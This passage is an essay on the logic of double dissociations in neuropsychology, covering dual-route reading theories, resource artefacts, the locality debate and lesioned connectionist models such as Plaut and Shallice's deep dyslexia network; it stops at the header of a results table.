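# Double dissociations from lesioned neural networks that have no modules

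## What a double dissociation is and what it was taken to show

In a double dissociation, one damaged system fails at task 1 but can still do task 2, and another damaged system shows the reverse. The term comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain injury changes thought and behaviour. Neuropsychologists long treated the pattern as their best evidence that two abilities depend on separate components, or modules, of the mind. From the late 1970s, and mostly in the 1990s, researchers tested that inference in a way that is impossible with patients. They trained artificial neural networks that had no module for either task, damaged them, and looked for the same pattern. Some reported finding it. Others replied that it disappears in larger networks, or that the finding depends on what "module" means. The dispute matters again because researchers now disable parts of far larger networks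 to learn what each part does, and make much the same kind of inference.

### Two patients who misread in opposite ways

The clearest examples come from reading aloud. Regular words, such as "mint", follow the usual correspondence between letters and sounds, while irregular words, such as "pint", break it. Non-words, such as "slint", are pronounceable strings that aren't real words. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), a review of what can be learned about damaged brains from damaged networks, gives the scores of two patients, KT and WB. KT read every regular word and non-word correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular words. WB read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

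KT's disorder is surface dyslexia and WB's is phonological dyslexia. Surface dyslexics tend to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular. The two patients whom Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues described in *Surface dyslexia* (1983) read "broad" as "brode" and "steak" as "steek". They also confused words that sound alike, taking "soar" to mean a tool that cuts. They seem to have worked out a word's sound from its letters and then searched for a meaning to fit the sound.

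KT alone supplies a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task much more than another. That is weak evidence for separate components, because irregular words may simply be harder. If one mechanism reads all words, an injury that weakens it will impair the hard ones first. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which nobody would explain by positing a mechanism for each. In experiments on rats published in 1930, Karl Lashley found that destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while lesions of up to 50 per cent left the habit of running a simpler maze intact. A rat missing a third of its cortex would therefore show a clean dissociation between the two mazes, but this would not be good evidence that a separate area handles the simpler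 one.

WB's case rules out this explanation. If irregular words were just harder to read than non-words, an injury that abolished the ability to read non-words should have abolished the ability to read irregular words too. The two patients form a double dissociation, which is a pair of single dissociations in opposite directions, found in two damaged systems or after two lesions.

KT and WB also seem to meet a stricter condition, the crossover, in which each damaged system outperforms the other on one of the two tasks. KT is far better than WB at non-words, and WB is better than KT at irregular words if WB's score of 90 per cent for real words holds even roughly for irregular ones. Without a crossover, two patients can still differ in which task they do better, even though one is worse than the other at both. Different amounts of damage to a single shared resource may then be enough to produce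 the pattern.

Calling one score "much better" than another also requires a standard. Crawford and colleagues proposed in 2003 that the difference between a patient's two scores should be statistically significant. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (2003), objected that researchers often judged "high" and "low" by eye, and showed why the correlation between the two tests matters. When two scores normally rise and fall together, a patient with two middling scores that do not match can be rarer than one with two extreme scores that do.

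### Where the idea comes from

Bates and colleagues trace the reasoning behind double dissociations to the French physician Bouillaud, who in 1825 considered two activities functionally separate if each could break down without the other. They credit Hans-Lukas Teuber with the first clear operational definition, in 1955.

Lesions of both temporal lobes impair the ability to tell things apart by sight, and Teuber wanted to know whether that part of the brain is specifically visual. As Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010), a philosophical study of the method, Teuber held that it was not enough to show that such lesions spare discrimination by touch, because sight might merely be the more vulnerable of two abilities that both depend on the temporal lobes. Better evidence would come from a lesion somewhere else that impaired touch and spared sight. Teuber called this combination a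 double dissociation and said that "conclusive proof" requires it, but Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out as early as 1968 that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty.

Teuber's definition required the two patients to have lesions in different places. Cognitive neuropsychology, a research programme that emerged in the 1960s, dropped this requirement. It studied the mind rather than the brain, and used patients to choose between theories of how people without injuries read, remember or recognise objects. For KT and WB, the question was therefore what the normal reading system must be like if it can break down in both of these ways, wherever the injuries were.

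### From the patients to two routes

The best-known answer is the dual-route model of reading aloud. In the lexical route, the reader recognises the written word as a whole and retrieves its stored pronunciation. This works for "pint" but not for "slint", which has no stored pronunciation. The non-lexical route assembles a pronunciation from rules that link letters to sounds. It can read "slint" but makes "pint" rhyme with "mint". Either route can read a regular word. Damage to the lexical route leaves a reader like KT, who reads regular words and non-words fluently but tends to regularise exceptions. KT's 47 per cent suggests that the damage was partial. Damage to the non-lexical route leaves a reader like WB, who reads words much better than non-words.

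*Models of Reading Aloud* (Coltheart and colleagues, 1993) defended this architecture, and *DRC* (Coltheart and colleagues, 2001) presented it as a computer program, the Dual Route Cascaded model. The program reproduces both disorders once its users change the right settings. With one route fully disabled, it regularises every irregular word and reads everything else perfectly, a purer surface dyslexia than anyone has seen in a patient. Coltheart replied that the purity of real cases depends on how the two routes are arranged in the brain, which the model does not specify. This is a fair defence, but it means that the absence of pure cases cannot count against the theory.

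Bullinaria notes that other researchers have explained the data from the same patients with modules arranged one after another rather than in parallel routes.

The inference from the patients to the modules has the following steps. The first three premises are assumptions that Davies finds in the practice of cognitive neuropsychology.

1. The normal mind consists of components, each of which makes a somewhat independent contribution to performance.
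2. Damage can impair or remove a component, or a connection between components, but it adds nothing new, and the undamaged components go on working as before. Coltheart called this assumption subtractivity; Alfonso Caramazza called it transparency.
3. All people without brain injury have the same components, connected in the same way, even if some people's work better than others'.
4. One patient is impaired at task 1 and not at task 2, and a second patient is impaired at task 2 and not at task 1.
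5. A difference in difficulty between the tasks could explain either patient but not both.
6. The best explanation is therefore that task 1 relies on some component that task 2 does not need, and task 2 on some component that task 1 does not need.

The conclusion still allows the tasks to share many components, such as those that KT and WB presumably both use to identify letters and to move their lips.

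The third premise is needed because KT and WB are different people whom researchers tested only after their injuries. Without it, their scores might reflect two differently organised minds rather than two injuries to the same kind of mind. The second premise allows the researcher to treat what remains after damage as part of the normal system. Humphreys, Heinke and Yoon point out in *Cognitive Neuropsychology and Computational Modelling* (2005) that anyone who takes the pronunciation "brode" for "broad" as evidence about the normal letter-to-sound rules is assuming that the injury left those rules unchanged.

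The first premise assumes that modules of some kind exist, so evidence from patients can help decide which modules there are but not whether there are any. A researcher who does not accept this premise has to infer modularity from the double dissociation alone, and any system that produces the pattern without modules would be a counterexample to that inference.

### Four things "module" can mean

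Whether a system has modules depends on the definition, and the later disputes turn on at least four.

The strictest definition is Jerry Fodor's, from 1983. A Fodorian module deals with one kind of input, is innate and hard-wired, does not draw on general-purpose processes, and is "informationally encapsulated", meaning it has access to only a limited part of the information in the rest of the mind. Visual illusions are the standard illustration of encapsulation. For example, two lines can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023), Shallice thought these conditions too rigid for neuropsychology. In the case of reading, nobody is born with a store of English spellings, so a lexical route cannot be an innate module, regardless of what KT and WB can read.

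Max Coltheart used "module" in a much looser sense. According to Bullinaria, Coltheart's 1985 definition does not require a module to be hard-wired, innate or encapsulated. This is close to the everyday sense in which furniture or a stereo system is modular because it consists of parts that each do their own share of the work. The two-route model requires only modules of this sort.

In a third, anatomical sense, a module is a separate piece of tissue or, in a network, a separate group of units. Teuber asked about this kind of separation. Either it or functional separation can exist without the other. Lashley allowed that two functions might occupy the same region. Two components with quite different functions may also lie so close together that nearly every injury destroys both.

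The weakest sense requires only specialisation, meaning that a part contributes more to one task than to another but may contribute to both. Shallice's notion of functional differentiation is somewhat stronger, though much weaker than Fodor's. He counts two subsystems as functionally different if one can operate without the other, perhaps less efficiently, and if what strengthens or weakens one need not affect the other in the same way.

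Much of the disagreement over the simulations is about whether to use "module" in the second sense or the fourth. Depending on the sense used, a researcher who finds that two parts of a network are unequally important for two tasks can report either a double dissociation without modules or the discovery of the modules. Bullinaria, a self-described cynic on this point, suggests that modellers would do better to describe their models and avoid the word.

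### Networks that hold everything in the same weights

The rival to boxes and arrows was connectionism, the modelling of mental processes with networks of simple units loosely based on neurons. Each unit has a level of activity, usually between 0 and 1. Each connection between units has a weight, a positive or negative number that fixes how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. To find its own activity, a unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through an S-shaped function that squeezes it into the permitted range:

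outputᵢ = sigmoid( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · activityⱼ )

In a typical model of reading, one layer of units represents the letters of a word and another represents its sounds. A hidden layer sits between them, and the modeller does not choose in advance what its units represent.

The weights start out random and the network's output is nonsense. Training consists of presenting a word, comparing the output with the correct pronunciation, and computing an error E, often half the sum of the squared differences. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that most reduces the error:

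Δw = −η · ∂E/∂w

The constant η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the modeller repeats it thousands of times over the whole word list. The modeller does not write a rule for "-int" or an entry for "pint" into the network.

All the words share the same weights, so training on one word affects others. Bullinaria showed this by giving a partly trained reading network extra training on single words and measuring its error on "tint". Training on "dint" reduced the error because the same weight changes suit both words. It helped more than training on "tint" itself, because the network already read "tint" almost correctly and had little left to adjust. Training on "pint" increased the error, and training on "comb", which has nothing relevant in common with "tint", had almost no effect. This kind of network is called distributed because each item is carried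 by many units and each unit helps to carry many items. No single part of it stores "tint", and no part is reserved for regular or irregular words.

Such a network can still read both regular and irregular words. Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained one on 2,897 words of one syllable in 1989, and it pronounced more than 97 per cent of them correctly with a single mechanism. It was worse than adult readers at non-words, which for a time gave defenders of two routes a good reply. In *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (1996), Plaut, McClelland and colleagues changed how the network represents letters and sounds. The new version learned all of its 2,998 training words and read non-words about as well as people do. After that it was hard to maintain that no single mechanism could pronounce both an irregular word like "pint" and a non-word like "slint", so the case for two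 routes had to rest less on normal reading and more on patients like KT and WB.

### Lesioning a network

A modeller can damage a trained network by removing hidden units or connections, which resembles the loss of tissue. Multiplying all the weights by a number below one weakens the whole network evenly, and adding random noise to the weights corrupts it throughout. Bullinaria considers focal damage, which removes neighbouring units or connections, suitable for modelling stroke, and diffuse damage to all the weights suitable for modelling Alzheimer's disease. Some patients recover part of what they lost, so a fair comparison may require retraining the damaged network for a while before testing it.

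Networks have advantages over patients for testing the inference. The modeller knows how the system performed before the lesion and exactly what the lesion removed. The modeller can also lesion any number of identical copies, which guarantees the third premise, that all the normal systems are alike.

The second premise does not always hold. Humphreys and colleagues describe a network with two routes from seeing an object to selecting an action, one through the object's meaning and one direct. When they damaged the direct route, the network failed to select the right action when shown an object, even though the route through meaning was intact and sufficient for the task. The damaged route kept sending noise, which pushed the action units away from the correct answer. When given only the object's name, the network chose correctly because the damaged route then carried no signal. Some patients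 with a disorder called visual apraxia behave the same way, which is hard to explain if damage only removes function.

In a large distributed network, small lesions have very little effect. Each output unit sums many contributions, and if each is a small fraction of the total, many must be lost before the output is wrong. Performance therefore declines gradually as damage grows, much as it often does in brains. This is called graceful degradation.

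Graceful degradation also makes a double dissociation look unlikely. If every unit contributes to every item, damage anywhere should weaken performance on all of them, and the items the network learned least securely should fail first, whichever units the modeller removes. That would yield single dissociations, always in the same direction. Bullinaria's single-route reading networks behaved this way. When damaged, they read like surface dyslexics such as KT, including the regularised errors, and never like phonological dyslexics such as WB. Shallice, surveying the field in 1988, knew of no case in which two lesions to a properly distributed network had produced a strong double dissociation.

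A single clear double dissociation in a network with no module for either task would refute the inference from double dissociations to separate modules. Failing to find one in several networks would not confirm the inference, because another network might still produce one. The simulations that followed therefore tested whether two different lesions, each made to a separate copy of such a network, can impair the first task in one copy and the second task in the other.

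## What follows from a double dissociation by logic alone

We can show on paper, without training a network, that part of the inference can fail. We describe a system with no separate modules for two tasks and work out what damage would do to it. Tim Shallice worked through several such systems in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, although he defended the method.

### One resource, two opposite dissociations

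In the simplest case, both tasks depend on a single system with a certain amount of some resource, perhaps working nerve cells or storage space. Damage reduces the resource, and losing it never improves performance on either task. Performance on the two tasks may still fall at different rates, which is enough to produce two dissociations in opposite directions. Shallice called a dissociation that arises this way a resource artefact.

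For a worked example, let r be the share of the resource that an injury leaves, between 0 and 1. Performance on task 1 falls in step with the damage, while performance on task 2 survives mild damage and then collapses:

score on task 1 = r

score on task 2 = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²)

| Resource left (r) | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
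| 0.3 | 30% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% |

Patient A, who keeps 70 per cent of the resource, scores 70 per cent on task 1 and 84 per cent on task 2. Patient B, who keeps 30 per cent, scores 30 per cent on task 1 and 16 per cent on task 2. A does better on task 2 than on task 1, and B does the reverse, although their injuries differ only in severity. Devlin and colleagues later found that severity can matter in this way in a simulated network of word meanings too.

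Patient B is also worse than patient A at both tasks. A single resource cannot produce a crossover, where A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other. If A beats B on task 1, A must have more of the resource, because a patient with the same amount or less could not score higher. A must then do at least as well as B on task 2. This holds for curves of any shape, as long as neither score ever falls as r rises.

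Many neuropsychologists use a different safeguard and require each patient's better score to lie within the normal range, which Shallice calls a classical dissociation. Davies points out that two patients can meet this requirement without showing a reliable crossover. Suppose the normal range starts at 80 per cent. One patient scores 95 on task 1 and 79 on task 2, and another scores 40 and 81. Each has one normal and one impaired score, in opposite directions, but their scores on task 2 differ by only two points, which may be due to chance. A single resource could then explain both patients' scores if, as it shrinks, scores on task 2 level off at about 80 per cent while scores on task 1 keep falling.

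Whether double dissociations are immune to resource artefacts therefore depends on how they are defined. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, count only crossovers as double dissociations, which makes double dissociations fully immune by their definition. They still rejected the inference to modules, for a different reason.

### Ruling out a single quantity

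The proof about crossovers assumes that more of the resource helps both tasks. Ganis and Chater designed a network for which this is false. It draws one of two figures by computing each new value of x from the previous two:

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

Plotting each value against the previous one gives a spiral when λ is below 2 and a closed loop when λ is above 2. The network draws spirals with λ set to 1.95 and loops with λ set to 2.05. A large group of units carries out each step of the calculation, and no unit matters more to one shape than to the other.

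Removing connections multiplies λ by some factor. The factor is below 1 if most of the lost connections were excitatory, which means they raised activity, and can be above 1 if most were inhibitory. With a factor of 0.95, the loop setting drops to about 1.95 and the network can draw only spirals. With a factor of 1.05, the spiral setting rises to about 2.05 and the network can draw only loops.

Changing one quantity produces this complete crossover. The example is contrived, since both settings lie within 2.5 per cent of the critical value, and Ganis and Chater concede that one such system does not show that a large class of brain-like networks would behave the same way. Even so, a crossover rules out a single resource that helps both tasks but is compatible with a single quantity that helps one task and harms the other.

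Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had already objected that one process can produce double dissociations as well as single ones. They proposed a stricter criterion, the reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some patients or conditions and move in opposite directions across others.

Each patient can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the task 1 score on the horizontal axis and the task 2 score on the vertical axis. If a single quantity governs both tasks and helps both, the points lie on a line that may bend but never falls from left to right. If it helps one task and harms the other, the line never rises. Patients A and B from the table, at (70, 84) and (30, 16), fit a rising line. With a third patient, C, at (50, 95), the line would have to rise from B to C and then fall from C to A, so neither kind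 of single quantity could explain all three. Two patients can never show a reversed association, because a line that only rises or only falls can always be drawn through two points.

Ganis and Chater's network does not meet this criterion. On a graph with loops on the horizontal axis and spirals on the vertical, the undamaged network is in the top right corner because it draws both. One lesion moves it to the top left and the other to the bottom right. A line through the three points is flat and then drops, so it never rises.

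The two dyslexic patients, KT and WB, probably meet this requirement when a healthy reader is added as the third point. KT reads non-words better than WB but irregular words worse, so the two scores move in opposite directions between the patients. A healthy reader scores higher than WB on both, provided that WB's 90 per cent for real words also holds for irregular words and is reliably below normal.

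A reversed association rules out any theory in which performance on both tasks depends on a single quantity, with performance on each task always rising or always falling as that quantity increases. Dunn and Kirsner offered it as a way to discover functionally independent processes, but it does not support a conclusion that strong. It shows that performance depends on at least two quantities, which need not belong to two modules, and neither has to affect only one task.

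A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a system has two components, that a and b are the shares of each that survive an injury, and that

score on task 1 = a² · b

score on task 2 = a · b²

Both components take part in both tasks, and losing either one completely abolishes performance on both tasks. Halving a gives scores of 25 and 50 per cent on the two tasks, and halving b gives 50 and 25. With the undamaged system's scores of 100 and 100, these form both a crossover and a reversed association. The standard inference, that each task relies on some component the other does not need, would be wrong here. Davies calls such cases complementary resource artefacts, and he gives the same explanation for the word-reading network that David Plaut lesioned in 1995.

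### Systems with no boundary between the tasks

The system in that calculation has two distinct components. Shallice also listed systems that can produce double dissociations without having discrete components for the two tasks. His clearest example is the visual field. Neighbouring cells in the brain's visual areas respond to neighbouring places in the scene, so the tissue forms a map, and a small injury leaves a blind patch, or scotoma. One patient might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the point of gaze and nothing at 15 degrees, and another might show the reverse. This is a clean double dissociation, but Shallice thought it made little sense to assign the two positions to different subsystems.

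The inference is partly right here. Different cells handle the two positions, so the scotomas do reveal specialisation, which is the weakest sense of "module". But it would be a mistake to infer a 9-degree unit and a 15-degree unit with a boundary between them. Testing more patients could expose that mistake, because scotomas can occur anywhere in the visual field and the cases would not divide into two types.

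Shallice's list also includes overlapping regions and coupled systems. If task 1 uses the left two-thirds of a strip of tissue and task 2 uses the right two-thirds, an injury at either end impairs only one task, even though each task shares half of its tissue with the other. In coupled systems, two parts constantly exchange signals and neither works alone, but damage to one part may still impair one task more than the other.

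Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) makes a similar argument with an example from the body rather than the brain. Suppose that two tasks share all their mechanisms except for one tiny component specific to each. Damage to only one of these components will produce an arbitrarily extreme dissociation. For example, one person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. Someone who knew no anatomy might wrongly infer that people have two digestive systems.

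The cautious form of the inference still holds for the allergies, because the body does handle prawns and peanuts differently, even if the difference is a minor piece of chemistry. But the example shows that two tasks can each need something the other does not without being performed by different systems. A diagram that gives each task its own box or route encourages readers to assume that the systems are different.

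Chater's example of two athletes is a problem even for the cautious form. One has blisters from throwing the javelin too much but can still put the shot, and the other has the reverse problem. Both events use the whole hand and differ only in how hard they press on each part of it. The example has the same structure as the calculation with a and b, in a more familiar system.

Chater also describes a case in which the two tasks do not differ even in that respect. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. A person who injures that hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left, while a person who injures a leg can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The dissociation comes entirely from the workarounds available for each task. Davies notes that such workarounds need not violate subtractivity, the assumption that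 damage adds no new components, since the left hand was already there. But a preserved score may then reflect a way of doing the task that the person never used before the injury, so it would be a poor guide to the normal system.

Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, builds a general theory on possibilities like this one. Following the Soviet psychologists Vygotsky and Luria and the physiologist Anokhin, Guiral identifies a psychological function by the useful result it achieves, whatever parts of the brain achieve it. The formal version describes a person's state as a pair. The first part contains the current need, the expected result and the result obtained, and the second is the configuration of brain networks in use. An injury can force the configuration to change while the function, as Guiral defines it, continues. The new configuration may be slower, more tiring or more dependent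 on outside cues, and a clinician who thinks in modules may mistake these changes for additional deficits. On this view, a double dissociation shows two different reorganisations of a distributed system. Guiral reports no test of the theory. Until it yields a prediction that modular theories do not share, it offers another possible explanation of double dissociations but no evidence against the modular one.

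Chater still accepts patients as a source of evidence. He thinks even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it, and he cites phonological dyslexia, which some connectionist models of reading struggle to explain. But the evidence then comes from comparing particular models with particular patients, and the double dissociation has no special status.

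### Whether undamaged parts work as before

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that the premise that undamaged components go on working as before, which she called the locality assumption, is probably false in general. It would be plausible if the components were encapsulated in Fodor's sense, since a component that takes little information from the others is little affected when they fail. Farah proposed instead that processing in the brain is graded, distributed and interactive, and she compared what one would infer from three known dissociations with and without the locality assumption.

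One of the three concerns visual attention. After damage to the parietal lobe on one side of the brain, some patients can still direct their attention to either side of a scene, but they are very slow to notice a target on the side opposite the injury if a cue has just drawn their attention to the other side. Someone who assumes locality will infer that the patients have lost a component that disengages attention. In Farah's alternative, places in the scene compete for attention and the injury weakens the competitors on one side, so the model needs no such component. A weakened place can still attract attention when nothing competes with it, but has difficulty doing so when a place on the other side already has attention.

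The other two examples were patients who had lost knowledge specifically of living things, and patients who could not say whose face they saw but showed signs of recognition on indirect tests. In all three cases, Farah thought dropping locality led to a more plausible picture of the normal mind. If she is right about attention, an impairment that looks like the loss of one part can come from an imbalance among the parts that remain.

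Plaut (1994), in *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, disagreed about which assumption was at fault. Parallel distributed processing is connectionists' name for computation in distributed networks. The disagreement depends on what it means for a component to work as before. After a lesion, each surviving unit in such a network still follows the same formula, and its output changes only because its inputs have changed. In that sense, locality also holds in Farah's account of attention. Her account gives up the idea that each component has its own mental operation, such as disengaging.

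The network Humphreys and colleagues used to model visual apraxia fits Plaut's description. Its route through meaning worked as before, but noise from the damaged route swamped the result. Plaut's distinction therefore preserves the assumption but doesn't make it much more useful to a neuropsychologist, who sees only the patient's behaviour and not what each component computes. If damage in one place can disrupt what an intact component contributes, a patient's failure at a task does not show that the task normally needs the damaged part.

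Later commentators also questioned the definitions. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, found Farah's treatment of locality too loose for anyone to judge whether her models violate it. Bischof (1997), in *Locality, modularity, and computational neural networks*, complained that Farah and her critics had often used "locality" and "modularity" interchangeably. He distinguished the two and defended a "weak" modularity. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) makes the converse point to Plaut's: a theorist can give up locality and still hold that single units stand for single items. Many cognitive neuropsychologists had already done so, and giving up locality is therefore not an argument for distributed networks in particular.

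### A best explanation instead of a proof

In *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001), Van Orden, Pennington and Stone objected to the method as a whole. They argued that researchers who look for dissociations already assume that modules exist, so the dissociations cannot be evidence for them. The method also depends on pure cases, meaning patients whose injury affects one module and spares the rest, but researchers have never agreed on which symptoms should disqualify a patient. Supporters of rival theories can therefore dismiss each other's cases as impure and look for purer ones, and every new dissociation is a reason to split the mind into more modules. The paper's main example is the pair of reading disorders that KT and WB represent.

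Davies answers this sort of objection by saying that the inference was never meant as a proof. No body of evidence entails the theory that explains it, yet nobody, he remarks, publishes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much". On his account, cognitive neuropsychologists infer to the best explanation. They draw up a shortlist of theories that could explain the data and choose the one that is most probable and explains the most. A counterexample therefore adds another theory to the shortlist but doesn't refute the inference.

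He applies this to the history of the field. When theories were diagrams of boxes and arrows, a diagram with a separate box for each task gave at least a sketch of an explanation for a double dissociation. A diagram in which both tasks used all the same boxes explained nothing, so separate boxes were the only serious explanation available. Lesioned networks made other explanations detailed enough to take seriously as well.

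Davies is less convincing when he says that the practice never rested on a special rule of inference. Teuber wrote of "conclusive proof", and Shallice himself complained in 1988 that explanations by separate subsystems had begun to be treated as almost having "the force of a logical inference". But Andrew Ellis and Andrew Young warned in their textbook that year against treating double dissociations as a royal road to the structure of the mind. Some researchers evidently claimed more than others. The defence does not depend on this history, however, because an argument to the best explanation can be sound even if some who used it mistook it for a proof.

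It does depend on probabilities. If two theories compete, a finding favours whichever theory made it more likely, and the strength of the support is the ratio

Pr(double dissociation | two routes) / Pr(double dissociation | one route)

Davies works this out for an imaginary brain with only two locations, left and right. If there is one route, it occupies the whole brain, and the chance that two patients show a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two routes, they are equally likely to be spread over the whole brain or to lie in separate locations. If they are spread over the whole brain, the chance is again 0.001. If they lie in separate locations, the chance is 0.1 when the two patients have injuries in different places and zero when the injuries are in the same place. When nobody knows where the injuries are, the average chance for two routes is 0.0255, so the double dissociation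 is 25.5 times as likely with two routes as with one.

If scans show that the injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. So Teuber's requirement of separate lesion sites, which cognitive neuropsychology had dropped, has some value even for theories that are only about the mind. The increase depends on the routes being in the same places in both patients. If the routes are as likely to be in swapped places as in the same ones, the ratio goes back to 25.5.

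A ratio of 25.5 still does not settle which theory is true. If other evidence had made the one-route theory a hundred times more probable than the two-route theory, it would still be about four times more probable after the double dissociation. Davies makes this point himself, so he can say that a new rival explanation weakens the inference without refuting it.

How much it weakens the inference depends on the 0.001, which Davies chose for illustration. Suppose the chance of a double dissociation were 0.05 both in a system with one route and in a system with two routes spread over the whole brain. The average for two routes would then also be 0.05, the ratio would be 1, and the double dissociation would favour neither theory.

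How researchers find their patients also matters. Davies's figures are for two unselected patients, whereas neuropsychologists look for striking cases and publish those. With a chance of 0.001 for each pair, someone who examined 1,000 independent pairs would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one double dissociation in people with a single route. For two routes the chance would be about 82 per cent, so the ratio would drop from 25.5 to about 1.3. A report of two striking patients is therefore hard to weigh without knowing how many others the researchers passed over. Likewise, a single double dissociation from a lesioned network without separate modules shows only that the probability in such a system is above zero. To weaken the inference in practice, the modeller has to show that such cases are not extremely rare.

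## Damage at two places in a network that reads words

The best-known double dissociation in a lesioned network concerns concrete and abstract words. Concrete words stand for things people can see or touch, such as "tree", and abstract words for things they can't, such as "evidence". A patient, PW, read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones. CAV could not read "milk" or "tree" but could read "applause", "evidence" and "inferior".

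PW did better than CAV on concrete words and CAV did better than PW on abstract words, so their scores form a crossover. With a healthy reader as the third point, they also form a reversed association, which no single quantity can explain. The scores come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but the differences are large. McClelland and Lupyan point out in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that researchers have used this contrast to argue for separate modules for abstract and concrete nouns.

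### The puzzle of deep dyslexia

PW had deep dyslexia. People with this condition make errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as "ocean" for "river". They also make visual errors, such as "sandals" for "scandal", and some errors that seem to combine the two. One patient read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". Deep dyslexics cannot read non-words at all, and the usual explanation is that they can no longer get from letters to sounds directly and have to go through the meaning of the word.

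Nearly all deep dyslexics also read concrete words better than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, list two more patients with differences as large as PW's: KF read 73 per cent of concrete and 14 per cent of abstract words, and DE read 70 and 10 per cent. CAV was the only exception they knew of. He made no more errors of meaning than expected by chance, but he read better when told a word's category, so he probably relied on meaning at least in part.

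These symptoms were awkward for box-and-arrow theories. In a 1987 review, Coltheart, Patterson and Marshall complained that no proposed architecture contained a component whose loss would produce all of them. Researchers usually attributed errors of meaning to damage at one point on the route through meaning, and difficulty with abstract words to damage at another. If these were separate injuries, some patients should have had one without the other, but Coltheart, Patterson and Marshall knew of nobody who made errors of meaning but had no trouble with abstract words.

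### How a network settles into a meaning

In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice addressed the first part of this puzzle with a network that mapped the letters of 40 short words to their meanings. They represented each meaning as a subset of 68 features.

The task is hard for a network because spelling and meaning are almost unrelated. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they tend to produce similar activity in the layers that follow, but the network has to produce two different meanings. Hinton and Shallice solved this with feedback. Their network included clean-up units, which receive signals from the meaning units and send signals back to them. Activity goes round this loop, changing a little each time, until it reaches a stable pattern. This is called an attractor network, and the stable patterns are its attractors. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting patterns that lead to it.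 "Cat" and "cot" can therefore start with similar patterns in the meaning units and still reach different meanings, as long as each starts in the right basin.

Damage distorts the basins. The starting pattern for "cat" may now lie in the basin for "cot", so the network makes a visual error. The network may also make an error of meaning by settling on a word with a related meaning. Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and found both kinds of error after damage to almost any part of the network. Visual errors were more common after damage near the letters, and errors of meaning were more common after damage near the meaning units. So one injury can produce a mixture of errors that had seemed to require two injuries. But the features in this network described concrete things, so it could not be used to study the difference between PW and CAV.

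### A network for concrete and abstract words

In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) built a version of the network to read 20 concrete and 20 abstract words. Each concrete word was paired with an abstract word that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact", "rope" and "role", or "flea" and "plea". They described the words' meanings with 98 features. Sixty-seven came from the earlier network, such as "living" and "found in woods". The other 31, such as "has duration", were new and applied mainly to abstract words.

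The concrete words had 18.2 active features on average and the abstract words 4.7. Plaut and Shallice based this difference on work by Jones, who showed in 1985 that people find it much easier to think of things to say about some words than about others. This ease correlates strongly (0.88) with how readily a word calls up an image.

The first half of the network goes from letters to meaning. It has 32 letter units, eight for each of the four letters, a hidden layer of 10 units, the 98 meaning units, and 10 clean-up units in a loop with the meaning units. The meaning units also feed back to the hidden layer. Plaut and Shallice call the path from letters through the hidden layer to meaning the direct pathway. The second half goes from meaning to sound and has a similar layout, with 10 hidden units, 61 sound units and another 10 clean-up units.

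When the network reads "tart", the letters produce a pattern over the letter units, which passes through the hidden layer and produces a rough first pattern over the meaning units. Since "tact" shares three of its four letters with "tart", its first pattern is likely to be similar. The clean-up units respond to the rough pattern by raising the activity of some meaning units and lowering that of others. These changes then affect the clean-up units, and the process repeats until the meaning of "tart" is stable. The second half of the network turns this meaning into a pronunciation. It has seven groups of sound units, three for the consonants before the vowel, one for the vowel and three for the consonants after it. Unless one unit in each group has a probability above 0.6, the network counts as having given no response.

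Plaut and Shallice trained the first half with slightly noisy letters, so it had to reach the same meaning from varying inputs. After 4,700 passes through the word list, every meaning unit stayed within 0.1 of its correct value during the last three of eight steps. They trained the second half separately and then joined the two. The finished network pronounced all 40 words correctly.

Hinton and Shallice's network had no second half, from meaning to sound, so they decided which word it had "read" by comparing the pattern over its meaning units with the correct pattern for every word. Plaut and Shallice avoided this method because concrete and abstract words differ in how many features they have and how much they overlap with each other, so the comparison itself could favour one kind of word. They instead applied a test to the sound units that was the same for concrete and abstract words.

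### The two lesions

Plaut and Shallice lesioned five sets of connections in the first half of the network, one set at a time. For each lesion, they removed a random share of the set's connections and tested the network on all 40 words. They made 50 random lesions to each set at each level of severity. The table gives the average percentage of words read correctly after lesions to the two sets that matter most for the double dissociation.

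| Connections removed | Letter to hidden: concrete | Letter to hidden: abstract | Meaning to clean-up: concrete | Meaning to clean-up: abstract |
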